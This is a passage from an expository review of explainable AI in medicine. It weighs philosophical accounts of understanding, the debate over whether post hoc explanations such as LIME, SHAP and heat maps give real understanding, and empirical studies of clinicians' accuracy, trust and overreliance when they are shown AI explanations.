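| Predicting | Anticipating what the system will do | Expecting 0.05 for low blood pressure alone |
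| Intervening | Changing the inputs or the system to reach a goal | Correcting a mistyped lactate, or changing the 0.30 |
| Explaining | Giving causes, or describing how the parts work together | Saying that the two findings count far more together |
| Designing | Specifying the parts and how they produce suitable results | Writing a better formula |

Predicting means working out the score from the inputs, while intervening means working out what change would produce a desired result. Designing is the most demanding of these abilities. Speith and colleagues do not count training a neural network as designing it, because the person who trains it does not specify how it works.

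They draw the groups as a pyramid, with recognizing at the bottom and designing at the top, but they warn that people don't have to go through them in order. A programmer could explain every step that produced the score of 0.45 without knowing whether sepsis is plausible in this patient. A doctor might see immediately that it is implausible but be unable to explain the score.

A bedside clinician must be able to recognize the system's output and, above all, assess it. Speith and colleagues point out that recognizing the output is enough for someone who just follows the system's advice. A doctor has to decide whether to follow it, so she must notice when it is wrong for her patient. Roughly predicting the output helps her do this. If she expected a score of about 0.05 and the screen displays 0.45, she has a reason to check whether someone mistyped the lactate value. She should also be able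 to give the patient a partial explanation, but she does not need to change the formula.

A **patient** needs to recognize what the score means for her and assess whether to accept the advice, ask more questions or get a second opinion. In the hiring example, an applicant, April, also benefits from being able to intervene. If she learns which qualifications the program rewards, she can mention them in her application and get the interview she wants. Patients benefit less from this kind of intervention. If someone entered the patient's raised lactate as normal, her score would fall from 0.45 to 0.05, but she would be just as ill. A patient's useful interventions are mostly corrections, such as pointing out that the record belongs to someone else.

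A **developer** has to be able to intervene in the system itself, so they usually need to explain its failures well enough to know which part to change. If the hospital has asked for an interpretable model, the developer needs to design one.

An **auditor** examines a program's results across many patients. Speith and colleagues describe an auditor called Sam, who must assess whether the hiring program treats groups of applicants fairly and predict whether it will keep doing so. For the sepsis program, he might compare how many cases it misses among men and women, and judge whether the result would hold at another hospital. He could do both well even if he couldn't explain any individual score.

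Speith and colleagues criticize the phrase "sufficient understanding" in connection with the European Union's AI Act, and these lists show why a demand for it is hard to apply. An attribution that helps the doctor assess one score may not help the auditor, and the auditor's statistics may not help the patient.

### Testing for the abilities

Researchers can test abilities, but a careless test can give the wrong result. Speith and colleagues consider people who parrot an explanation without grasping it, and people who predict correctly by luck because the system has only a few possible outputs. They argue that such people aren't really explaining or predicting. To detect such cases, researchers should ask people to reformulate the explanation and to predict the outputs for a range of altered cases, not just ask whether they feel they understand.

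The sepsis example shows how much the choice of questions matters. Suppose the program displays an alert at a risk of 0.40 or more, and a researcher asks users which of the four possible patients will trigger one. Only the patient with both findings does, so a person who always answers "no alert" gets three out of four right. The doctor who subtracted the Shapley values gets all four right, because she expects risks of 0.05, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.45, and only the last reaches 0.40. Her misunderstanding appears only if the researcher asks for the risks themselves, two of which she gets wrong.

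A test can also miss understanding that a person has. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that abilities more plausibly result from a system's interpretability than constitute it, and the same objection applies to understanding. A stroke patient, for example, may understand why she needs treatment but be unable to say so. Speith and colleagues concede that abilities may not capture the whole concept of understanding, and offer them as a practical substitute. This seems right for designing studies, as long as nobody concludes that a patient who fails a spoken test has understood nothing.

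Krishnan thinks researchers should work directly on what they want from AI systems, such as fairness, rather than define understanding. Speith and colleagues answer that many of these goals fail because the same few abilities are missing, and that people who expect an explanation to improve fairness should be able to say how. For example, a hospital might buy an explanation tool to make its sepsis program safer, expecting that doctors will notice more wrong scores. It can check whether they do, and if they don't, it knows which step has failed.

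### Comprehension and enabledness

Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, divide understanding differently, into *comprehension* and *enabledness*. Comprehension is knowing that something is so, which people can usually put into words. Enabledness is knowing how to do or decide something. Both range from shallow to deep. Following a recipe is shallow enabledness, while deep enabledness means adapting to situations the recipe does not cover.

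In one of their examples, a bank's website rejects a customer's loan request. She asks the system what would have happened with a different income, amount or term. She reaches comprehension when she learns from the answers that the factors interact, and that small changes to several of them may work better than a large change to one. As she experiments further, she also becomes able to predict decisions and choose a loan that she can get, which is enabledness. The doctor who misread the Shapley values could have corrected herself in the same way.

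People can have much more theoretical knowledge than practical skill, or the reverse. Someone may know all about spinning wheels and the properties of fibres but not how fast to draw out the wool. Psychologists call such unused learning "inert knowledge". A doctor has it if she can recite the sepsis formula in a seminar but does not think of it when a patient with low blood pressure arrives. The nurse who learned the program by using it has more practical skill than theoretical knowledge.

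Buschmeier and colleagues argue that the reverse case has no real-life examples in its pure form, because deep enabledness always brings some comprehension with it. Yet they also mention native English speakers, who know exactly when to say "I am reading" rather than "I read" but often cannot explain the choice. Some skill with software could easily be just as hard to explain.

Buschmeier and colleagues accept that other people can observe comprehension only through abilities, so studies using their scheme and that of Speith and colleagues would often use the same tests. The six abilities are more useful for specifying what a particular user must be able to do. The division into comprehension and enabledness is more useful for planning training, since a lecture mainly produces comprehension and practice mainly produces enabledness. Buschmeier and colleagues also set aside the difference between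 understanding and knowledge, which they consider marginal at best, but the example of the man who knows about greenhouse gases only from television suggests that the difference is larger.

They distinguish what people think they have understood from what they have actually understood, and they expect the two to differ more for comprehension than for enabledness. In one study they cite, supervisors judged dental students' understanding less by what the students said than by how they moved. A student might claim to understand a procedure, but the way she positioned herself to look into the patient's mouth showed that she did not.

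### Understanding what a patient means

In German philosophy, "understanding" has an older and narrower sense. Wilhelm Dilthey wrote in 1894 that we explain nature but understand mental life. He meant that natural science connects events by causes and laws, whereas we make sense of other people through what their experiences and actions mean to them. Karl Jaspers, a psychiatrist who later became a philosopher, brought the contrast into medicine in *General Psychopathology* (1913). A psychiatrist can explain a patient's state as the effect of a brain disease, and can also understand how one state of mind arises from another, as when someone becomes angry after an attack. Jaspers thought that some delusions could not be understood in this way, so psychiatrists could only look for their causes.

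Suppose the patient with a sepsis risk of 0.45 refuses to go to intensive care. Her doctor may suspect a medical cause, since severe infections can make people confused. But if the patient's husband died in that unit last year, the doctor may understand the refusal without looking for a medical cause. The doctor probably has to consider both possibilities before deciding how to respond. The doctor can explain the sepsis score only by its causes, such as the raised lactate entered into the formula, because the program has no motives and the score means nothing to it. Even a doctor who understands the score well still has to ask the patient why she is refusing.

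## Whether a simplified account can give real understanding

A doctor who asks why her patient's risk score is high usually gets a simplified account, such as a straight line fitted near the patient or a short list of inputs. Taken literally, the account is false, because the network behind the score does not compute a straight line and uses more inputs than the list contains. Elgin would accept the account if it were true enough for the doctor's purpose. But some critics think the way post hoc methods work prevents them from giving real understanding.

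### The rationalization objection

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls the critics' argument the rationalization objection. In outline, it goes like this:

1. A post hoc account comes from a second model, which imitates the original one.
2. The second model computes its outputs differently from the original and sometimes gets different results.
3. An account that does not describe the real process behind an output is a rationalization, which gives no real understanding.
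4. Therefore, post hoc methods do not explain the outputs of opaque models.

Rudin argues that any post hoc explanation worth having must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model completely would be equal to it, and nobody would need the original. This is a good argument about explanations meant to cover every input, but an explanation can be wrong for some patients and still be right for the one being treated, just as *f*(*x*) = *x* was right about the absolute-value network for every positive input.

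In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (*Science*, 2021), Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues applied the objection to medicine. They argued that post hoc algorithms produce rationales that may not be the actual reasons for a prediction, or even be causally related to them. They used the term "ersatz understanding" for clinicians' resulting false belief that they understand the system better. Babic and Cohen (2023) later described these algorithms in a law article as "insincere-by-design".

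*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) gives an example of rationalization in which a manager rejects an improvement to the company's systems and blames the budget, when he is really worried about his own role. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the plan, but anyone who believes him will expect him to agree once the money arrives, and he won't. A program can't be insincere, but its rationalizations can create the same kind of false expectation. A doctor who is told that a score is high because of the patient's lactate will expect a lower score if the lactate is normal. If the score would stay the same, the account has misled her.

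Premise 1 is true of LIME and distilled trees, but not of every post hoc method. Software can run the original model to calculate Shapley values or to find which changes to the inputs would have reversed a decision. Sullivan (2024) notes in *SIDEs* that some researchers think what-if explanations of this second kind cannot be false, because they come from the original model. She replies that a program still has to choose a few what-if cases from a very large number, so these explanations simplify too.

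### Fleisher's appeal to science

Fleisher accepts premises 1 and 2 but denies premise 3. Scientists often gain understanding from accounts that use idealizations and so misdescribe the real process. An idealization is a deliberate falsehood that leaves out or distorts what does not matter for the account's purpose.

His main example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of an amount *n* of gas (*R* is a constant). The theory behind the law treats molecules as tiny elastic spheres that do not attract each other, and no such molecules exist. For one mole of carbon dioxide in 24.6 litres at 27°C, the law gives a pressure only about 0.4% higher than the more accurate van der Waals equation, which accounts for the molecules' size and attraction. For the same gas in half a litre at the same temperature, the law gives 49 atmospheres and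 the van der Waals equation about 39. Physicists know roughly where the law stops working, so they can use it safely elsewhere. A student who learns it understands something true about why a sealed can may burst in a fire.

Some idealizations leave out things that do make a difference. Vampire bats share blood with others that have failed to find food, and biologists explain this with a model in which bats that share do better in the long run because others share with them later. The model assumes an infinite population, which removes the effects of chance, and asexual reproduction. Chance and sexual reproduction both affect real bats, but including them would make the long-term benefit of sharing harder to see.

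Fleisher argues that LIME resembles these models in three ways. It replaces a complicated calculation with a simple sum. It sets the influence of some inputs to zero, for example by greying out parts of an image, just as the gas law sets attraction between molecules to zero to show that it hardly matters. And it concentrates on small changes to the case, the ones a user is most likely to care about.

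The comparison with the gas law is weakest for LIME's zeros. The zero in the gas law helps physicists because they know it is false. A radiologist who sees a greyed-out area on an X-ray, however, will probably think that the classifier did not use it. LIME can also give a zero to an input that mattered. If the designers limit an explanation to six parts, the seventh gets a zero no matter how much it contributed.

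Fleisher doesn't claim that these resemblances prove an account is good. The account also needs the usual support for a scientific model, such as accurate predictions, because anyone can invent a simple falsehood. He admits that successful uses of post hoc methods may be rare. The gas law is enough to support his conclusion, which is only that nothing in principle prevents such methods from giving significant understanding.

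### Heat maps of random networks

A 2018 test shows why resemblance to an idealization is not enough. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and found that some heat maps stayed much the same. According to Hatherley and colleagues, the study found that post hoc methods could produce reassuring explanations even for completely untrained models.

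For example, suppose a small network takes the contrast in two regions of an X-ray, which is 9 for the ribs and 1 for a faint shadow. It multiplies the ribs' contrast by 0 and the shadow's by 2, so its score of 2 comes entirely from the shadow.

| | Ribs | Shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Map of contributions, original weights (0 and 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Map of contributions, random weights (1 and −1) | 9 | −1 |
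| Map of contrast, either set of weights | 9 | 1 |

The contrast map may look sensible to a radiologist because the ribs really are there, but it contains no information about the network. It could still have all the features Fleisher lists, since it is simple, fades out part of the image and draws attention to the rest. The ideal gas law is different because its predictions depend on the state of the gas. If somebody heats a sealed container, the predicted pressure rises with the real pressure.

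Passing the test is only weak evidence for a method. A map that gave every contribution the wrong sign would also change when the model's weights changed, so it would pass the test and still mislead readers.

Later results have been mixed. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reports a proof by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing for inferring how a neural network behaves. Methods designed for one specific question did much better. Oh also cites proofs, one of them from 2025, that finding accounts that are both simple and faithful is computationally intractable for most complex models, and that finding concise circuits is often just as hard. These proofs concern the hardest cases, so a search may succeed for a particular model, but a hospital cannot count on better software to make approximation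 unnecessary.

### Sullivan's test for idealizations

Sullivan begins with an idealization that failed. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, it cut off pollution from roads after five kilometres but let pollution from farms travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the cut-off was later dropped. The gas law also contains a deliberate falsehood, so falsehood alone cannot explain why the model failed.

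Sullivan's framework for judging post hoc accounts has four stages. Researchers must decide what the account is for, choose a justifiable kind of idealization that suits this purpose, turn its standards into testable rules, and check how users interpret the result. An idealization can fail at any stage. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to help users decide whether to trust a model. Sullivan points out that patients often trust a diagnosis without understanding it, while in other settings people trust a decision only if they understand the reasons. So an account that is good enough for one purpose, trust or understanding, may not be good enough for the other.

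For the kind of idealization, she provisionally uses Strevens's view that a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the outcome. This is stricter than the bat model, which distorts things that do make a difference. She then considers several rules for testing it. If *b* is the opaque model and *e* is the simpler one, they are:

- *e*(*x*) = *b*(*x*) for every input *x*
- *b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*), where *X* is all the patient's inputs and *Y* is any set of them that the account treats as irrelevant
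- either of these holds with a probability above some threshold

The first rule requires the simpler model to copy every output. In a 2019 comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the opaque model only about 85% of the time. Even perfect agreement on a hospital's past patients would not guarantee agreement on new ones. If nearly all past patients with low blood pressure also had raised lactate, the copy could use one measurement and the original the other, and nobody would notice the difference until a patient had only one of the two signs.

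The second rule, which Sullivan calls elimination, tests the inputs themselves. It removes the inputs that an account rates as unimportant and expects the decision to stay the same, which is roughly the reverse of the deletion test that Bakumenko and colleagues recommend. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested this rule directly. She concludes that LIME and SHAP are at risk of failing as idealizations, partly because researchers have built classifiers for which both methods hid the most important input.

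### Two methods and one patient

Fleisher raised the further problem in a 2023 talk that different methods often disagree. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, also notes that LIME and SHAP can give very different explanations of the same prediction.

Suppose another sepsis program starts with a risk of 0.05. It adds 0.20 for a fever and 0.50 if the patient has a raised lactate, low blood pressure or both. It raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.50. A patient with all three findings has a risk of 0.75. One method removes each finding in turn and records how far the risk falls, and another calculates Shapley values relative to a patient with none of the findings.

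| Finding | Fall in risk if removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Raised lactate | 0 | 0.25 |
| Low blood pressure | 0 | 0.25 |

Only the fever matters under the removal method, but it matters least under the Shapley values. Both results are correct. Removing only the lactate leaves the risk at 0.75 because the low blood pressure still adds 0.50, whereas the Shapley values divide that 0.50 between the two findings.

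The disagreement becomes a problem when the screen displays a short list with no explanation of what it means. Suppose it displays only "fever" because the removal method gave the other findings a zero. This list fails Sullivan's elimination rule because removing both the lactate and the low blood pressure lowers the risk to 0.25 and cancels the alert, although removing either one alone makes no difference. A list of the two findings with the highest Shapley values passes, because the risk without the fever is still 0.55. That list could be shorter, since either finding alone would be enough for an alert.

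This shows that one of two conflicting accounts can be better for a given purpose, and that somebody with access to the model can test which one is. Without such a test, a vendor could try several methods and display whichever account doctors liked most, which Sullivan calls "explanation hacking". The result does not show that Shapley values are always better, since a doctor could still misread them by subtracting 0.25 for the lactate, as in the earlier sepsis example.

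### Bounded approximations

Oh defends post hoc methods as tools of scientific discovery. His principle of "bounded factivity" allows an account to be approximate if its users state the limits within which it is true and test what follows from it. He adds that scientists learn from an account of a model indirectly, by combining it with what they already know and checking the resulting ideas against new evidence.

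His example is Lukas Klein and colleagues' study of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Post hoc methods suggested that their best model relied on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve tissue more than on the insulin-producing beta cells, which usually get most of the attention. The accounts also led the researchers to look at the fat cells near the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. When they measured the distances, they found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

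The study supports Oh's claim that an imperfect account can lead to a discovery. But the evidence for the discovery came from the measurements, and it would have been just as strong if a researcher had guessed where to look. A doctor who reads an account beside a risk score usually has no time for a follow-up study. Oh also admits that he has not given "bounded" a measurable definition, so a hospital cannot yet use his principle to judge whether a particular approximation is close enough.

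Oh's later paper with Jin, *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), argues that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it do not together justify a claim about how the world works. The pneumonia model's asthma score, for example, was faithful to the model but false about patients. Oh and Jin still think that such a model and explanation can support hypotheses if there is outside evidence. *Put it to the Test* (2025) similarly holds that post hoc accounts can provide scientific understanding when they are part of a research process, and that researchers should therefore make them testable.

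The philosophers Knoks and Raleigh, who wrote *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models* (2025), asked in a short 2022 paper what makes an explanation of a network's output correct, good or acceptable. A sceptic could argue that nobody can tell whether a simplified account of an opaque model is good enough. Physicists can check the ideal gas law by adding back the missing terms and seeing that they hardly matter at low pressure, but people use post hoc methods because they don't understand the original model. Fleisher replies that scientists are in the same position with bats and the climate, which they also know only through models.

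A hospital with access to its software has a better reply, because an engineer can rerun a risk model thousands of times in an afternoon with one factor removed, which nobody can do with the evolution of bats. Oh makes a similar point about human experts, who often give reasons for their judgments that do not match how they reached them. Hatherley and colleagues ask why software should be held to a higher standard. One answer is that software is much easier to check, so there is less excuse for relying on an untested account of it.

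### What a method would have to show in a clinic

Suppose a program uses 46 inputs and its vendor wants to display two of them beside every alert. The vendor should first say what those two inputs explain. If they explain why the program raised the alert, the screen must make clear that they do not explain why the patient is ill. The screen should also state the basis for comparison, such as a patient with normal values.

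The vendor should then randomize the model's weights and confirm that the lists change, which is an easy way to detect a method that ignores the model.

The vendor next runs the elimination test, replacing the 44 unlisted inputs with the comparison values and checking whether the alert remains. The fever example showed that replacing inputs one at a time isn't enough, but 44 inputs form about 17.6 trillion possible groups, so the vendor has to test a sample. The sample should include groups of findings that often occur together, such as a raised lactate and low blood pressure. The tests should start from real patients and use medically possible replacement values, because a model may behave differently on patients who could not exist.

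The hospital also needs to know how often the lists fail, and for which patients. If a check of 300 randomly chosen alerts finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Even if the overall rate is acceptable, the lists might fail often for dialysis patients, whose blood results are often unusual. Where the lists are unreliable, the program should display the alert without a list. A program that uses LIME could do this automatically whenever the straight line fits badly.

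A list that passes all these tests may still mislead its readers. Researchers should check for this by asking doctors questions that the simplified account would lead them to answer wrongly, such as what the risk would be if only the lactate were normal. If many doctors answer wrongly and would treat patients differently as a result, the distortion is not harmless, even if the list is mathematically sound.

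Finally, the hospital must decide which clinical decisions doctors may use the list for. In the fever example, leaving out the fever doesn't affect whether the doctor should see the patient at once. But it could matter when she decides whether to look for an infection, so tests of the list that justify using it for the first decision do not justify using it for the second. Developers can use a less reliable method more freely, because they can check any suspicion it raises against the model before it affects a patient.

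## What studies of clinicians show about explanation and understanding

Researchers who show AI explanations to clinicians can measure the effect in several ways, but only some of these bear on understanding.

| Measure | Typical test | What it shows about understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Clinicians rate how clear or useful an explanation is | Nothing by itself, since people can like a false account |
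| Trust | Clinicians rate how willing they are to rely on the system | Nothing by itself, since trust can be misplaced |
| Agreement | Researchers count how often clinicians follow the advice | Nothing, unless they count right and wrong advice separately |
| Diagnostic accuracy | Researchers compare the final diagnoses with the correct ones | Little, since blindly following a good system also raises accuracy |
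| Prediction | Clinicians say what the system would do with a new or altered case | A direct test of whether they understand the model |
| Error detection | Researchers include cases in which the advice is wrong | A test of whether clinicians can assess an output |

Accuracy matters most to patients, but doctors with similar accuracy can differ greatly in understanding. Suppose a system gives the right diagnosis in 80 of 100 cases. One doctor always follows it and gets 80 right. A second doctor accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and rejects the other eight, but she finds the correct diagnosis in ten of the 20 cases where the system is wrong, so she gets 82 right. If they move to a hospital where the system is right in only 60 of 100 cases, the first doctor gets 60 right and the second gets 74, assuming she still accepts right answers and corrects wrong ones at the same rates.

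Error detection has a weakness as a test of understanding too, because a doctor may reject a wrong diagnosis without understanding the system. If the system reports a normal chest X-ray and she can see a collapsed lung, her medical training is enough for her to reject the report. To find out whether an explanation helped, researchers have to compare doctors who saw it with doctors who saw the same wrong advice without it.

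### Feeling that one understands

People often think they know how something works in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Speith and colleagues cite Rozenblit and Keil, who in 2002 measured people's understanding of everyday objects by asking them to explain the objects with diagrams. People systematically overestimated their own understanding.

An explanation of an AI system could easily produce the same illusion. A radiologist may glance at a heat map over a lung and feel that she knows why the classifier diagnosed pneumonia. Researchers can test this by asking her to rate her understanding and then giving her a task with right and wrong answers, such as predicting the output if the highlighted area were healthy. The gap between her rating and her performance shows how far she misjudged her understanding. The doctor who misread the Shapley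 values in the earlier sepsis example might have rated her understanding highly, in which case a study that collected only ratings would have counted the explanation as a success.

Wysocki, Mak and colleagues, in *Translating the machine* (2025), examined how 27 clinicians interpreted outputs from AI software used to look for eye damage caused by cancer drugs in eye scans. The ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists first received an introduction to the basic ideas of AI. According to Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), the clinicians' comprehension varied considerably across six types of output, and they often overestimated their understanding.

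### How often researchers test understanding

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which people evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. They counted 33 that explicitly measured understanding, of which 25 found a positive effect. But they accepted clinicians' ratings of how clear an explanation was, and even general usability questionnaires, as measures of understanding. Fewer than 33 studies must therefore have set a task with right and wrong answers, and they do not report how many. If clinicians overrate their own understanding, many of the 25 positive results may be too favourable.

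Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested for overreliance (following a system's advice when it is wrong) or a related safety problem. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. By contrast, 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust found that explanations increased it.

Most of the studies were also small. Thirty-three had ten or fewer evaluators, and 21 collected opinions or expert checks without measuring whether explanations changed anybody's diagnosis. Four took place in clinics with real or nearly real patients. The largest study, with 118 participants, compared two kinds of heat map with images altered to change the classifier's answer. The altered images did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, but Ud Din and colleagues count them in their total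 of 861 clinicians.

Some studies measure only plausibility. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, eye specialists rated the clinical plausibility of several kinds of heat map and gave the highest ratings to TRAST, a method the study introduced. These ratings show which maps look right to specialists, but a map can look right without containing any information about the network, as the contrast map in the earlier X-ray example would.

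Reviews of other kinds of data have found similar gaps. Ebraheem and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of voice and speech software and found that none had tested explanations with the people who would use them. Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 62 studies and found a lack of research on faithfulness, clinicians' trust and usability in real settings. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together. Without all three measures, it is hard to tell why an explanation did or did not improve performance.

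### Heat maps and other explanations of images

A study of brain tumours shows why researchers need to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice. Jin and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons graded each scan first without AI, then with the system's prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Ud Din and colleagues report these results:

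| What the surgeons saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The scan alone | 82.5% |
| The scan and the AI prediction | 87.7% |
| The scan, the prediction and a heat map | 88.5% |

Surgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%. The prediction accounted for 5.2 percentage points of the rise and the heat map for 0.8, which was not statistically significant. When the heat map led surgeons to change their minds, 31% of the changes were wrong. Ud Din and colleagues report that 23 of 34 studies found positive effects on decisions, and they cite this rise as an example. Because nearly all of it came from the prediction, the 23 studies are weaker evidence for explanations than they appear to be.

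More detailed explanations can reduce clinicians' accuracy and understanding. In a 2025 experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues on breast cancer, 28 clinicians saw increasingly detailed explanations: a confidence score, a map of the tumour's location, and a more detailed map with confidence levels. Their diagnoses were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest AI advice. They also found the system harder to understand, though they trusted it about as much. In a study of 16 orthopaedists, adding coloured heat maps to AI predictions did not improve accuracy.

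Researchers have known for some years how strongly wrong advice can affect radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the percentages of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

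| Radiologists' experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI gave a wrong suggestion. The researchers designed the system to gain their trust first and chose its error rate, so accuracy could drop less or more in an ordinary clinic. The experiment measured overreliance but did not test whether an explanation would reduce it.

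Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations made radiologists less likely to follow incorrect AI suggestions. The 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical information had this effect. People designed these explanations by hand, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to explanations of this type but not how well any particular method of generating them works.

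Some studies have found benefits. *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis*, a 2021 study of an eye infection, found that AI help could improve ophthalmologists' performance more when it came with explanations. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to benefit. More recently, *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* reported gains in screening for early diabetic eye disease. The display put boxes around up to 12 image patches that had contributed most to the model's result, and the researchers warned readers that some boxes might contain healthy tissue. However, only six ophthalmologists took part, and three of them had co-written the paper.

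Ud Din and colleagues think explanations based on examples are more promising than heat maps. In a 2024 study by Cabitza and colleagues, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In a 2025 experiment by the same group, ten readers who saw evidence for and against a diagnosis were more accurate than readers who saw a single prediction, and their trust better matched the system's reliability. Both designs give doctors alternatives to compare, which may stop them from accepting the first answer.

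Other studies tested explanations based on medical concepts that doctors already know, such as anatomical landmarks. In one, 46 clinicians at six hospitals found explanations of pregnancy ultrasound scans useful in about three-quarters of cases. For prostate MRI, ten radiologists rated heat maps and similar methods poorly. In a separate study of the same task, seven radiologists who used an interactive, concept-based explanation reported better understanding and scored tumours more accurately.

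These results justify further research, but they do not yet show that examples and concepts are better in general. The prostate studies used different designs, so something other than the type of explanation may have caused the difference. In a study with six clinicians, explanations based on concepts and typical examples increased the clinicians' confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. Ud Din and colleagues prefer such explanations to heat maps, but they mention this result in their discussion of heat maps, where readers may not notice that it counts against that preference.

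They also report that ten clinicians in another 2025 study complied with AI predictions 86% of the time. In one passage this figure refers to predictions that were deliberately wrong, and in another to all predictions. Complying with 86% of the wrong predictions would be alarming, but complying with 86% of all predictions would be reasonable if the system was right about that often.

### Intensive care and prescribing

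In intensive care, physicians often have to act before they can check whether advice is right. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, studied this in a simulated ward with six sepsis patients. Each physician examined a mannequin and the patient's data. An experimenter playing the nurse then asked how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give over the next hour. The physicians also received AI advice, some safe and some unsafe, while the researchers recorded where the physicians looked.

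Ud Din and colleagues report that doctors did not spend more time looking at explanations when the advice was unsafe, as they would be expected to if they used explanations to check suspicious advice. Viewing time is a better measure than asking doctors whether they found an explanation useful, but it is still indirect. A doctor may recognize a dangerous dose without needing to study the explanation, or may look at an explanation for a long time because it is confusing.

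Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units. The researchers showed the clinicians a program that warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates and gives three reasons for each alert. Two methods had produced different reasons for the same alert. In one example, the first method's main reason matched the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, while none of the second method's reasons did.

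The clinicians were not very worried about this disagreement as long as the alert was accurate. They said explanations matter most when a tool is new or a case is unusual, and less once they know the tool well. This is a sensible way to treat a reliable alarm, and it fits the earlier example of the nurse who learned to predict a program's scores through practice. But the researchers had chosen only cases in which the alert was correct. A clinician on a real ward has to decide what to do before she knows whether an alert is correct, and two conflicting lists of reasons are a serious problem if she relies on them to decide. The interviews do not show how the clinicians would have reacted to a false alarm with a convincing reason.

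### Physicians who take advice from language models

A language model can produce explanations in ordinary prose, which is easier to read than a heat map and can be more persuasive. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested several kinds of written advice by randomly assigning 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short text and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

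One group had no AI help. The other three received advice from GPT-4, which was an old model by then. One of these groups received a short answer with little or no explanation, another received a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, and the last received a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. The researchers did not correct any of the model's mistakes.

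| Form of advice | Right answers from the model | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 13 of 20 (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct. The group with step-by-step reasoning was also 7.2 points more accurate than the group with short answers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than the group with lists. This is one of the best results for explanations so far, and it comes from a randomized experiment that measured the diagnoses of a fairly large number of specialists instead of their opinions.

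Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow the model. The comparison with the ranked list supports this, although the model made different mistakes in each format, so the percentages do not refer to the same cases. The comparison with the short answer does not support it, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation.

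Part of the gain may have come from better advice. The model was right in one more of the 20 cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave a short answer, which could account for up to five percentage points of the 7.2-point difference. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in all three forms, the reasoning had no significant advantage, though they point out that this excludes the cases where the advice made the most difference. The reasoning still had an advantage in another analysis, which adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that advice with step-by-step reasoning improved diagnoses, but weaker evidence that it did so by improving understanding.

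The radiologists found all three forms about equally helpful, even though accuracy differed between them. Asking only about helpfulness would have missed this difference, which was the main result. The researchers did not ask anyone to predict the model's output for an altered case. Whether the model's written steps describe how it reached the diagnosis is a separate question.

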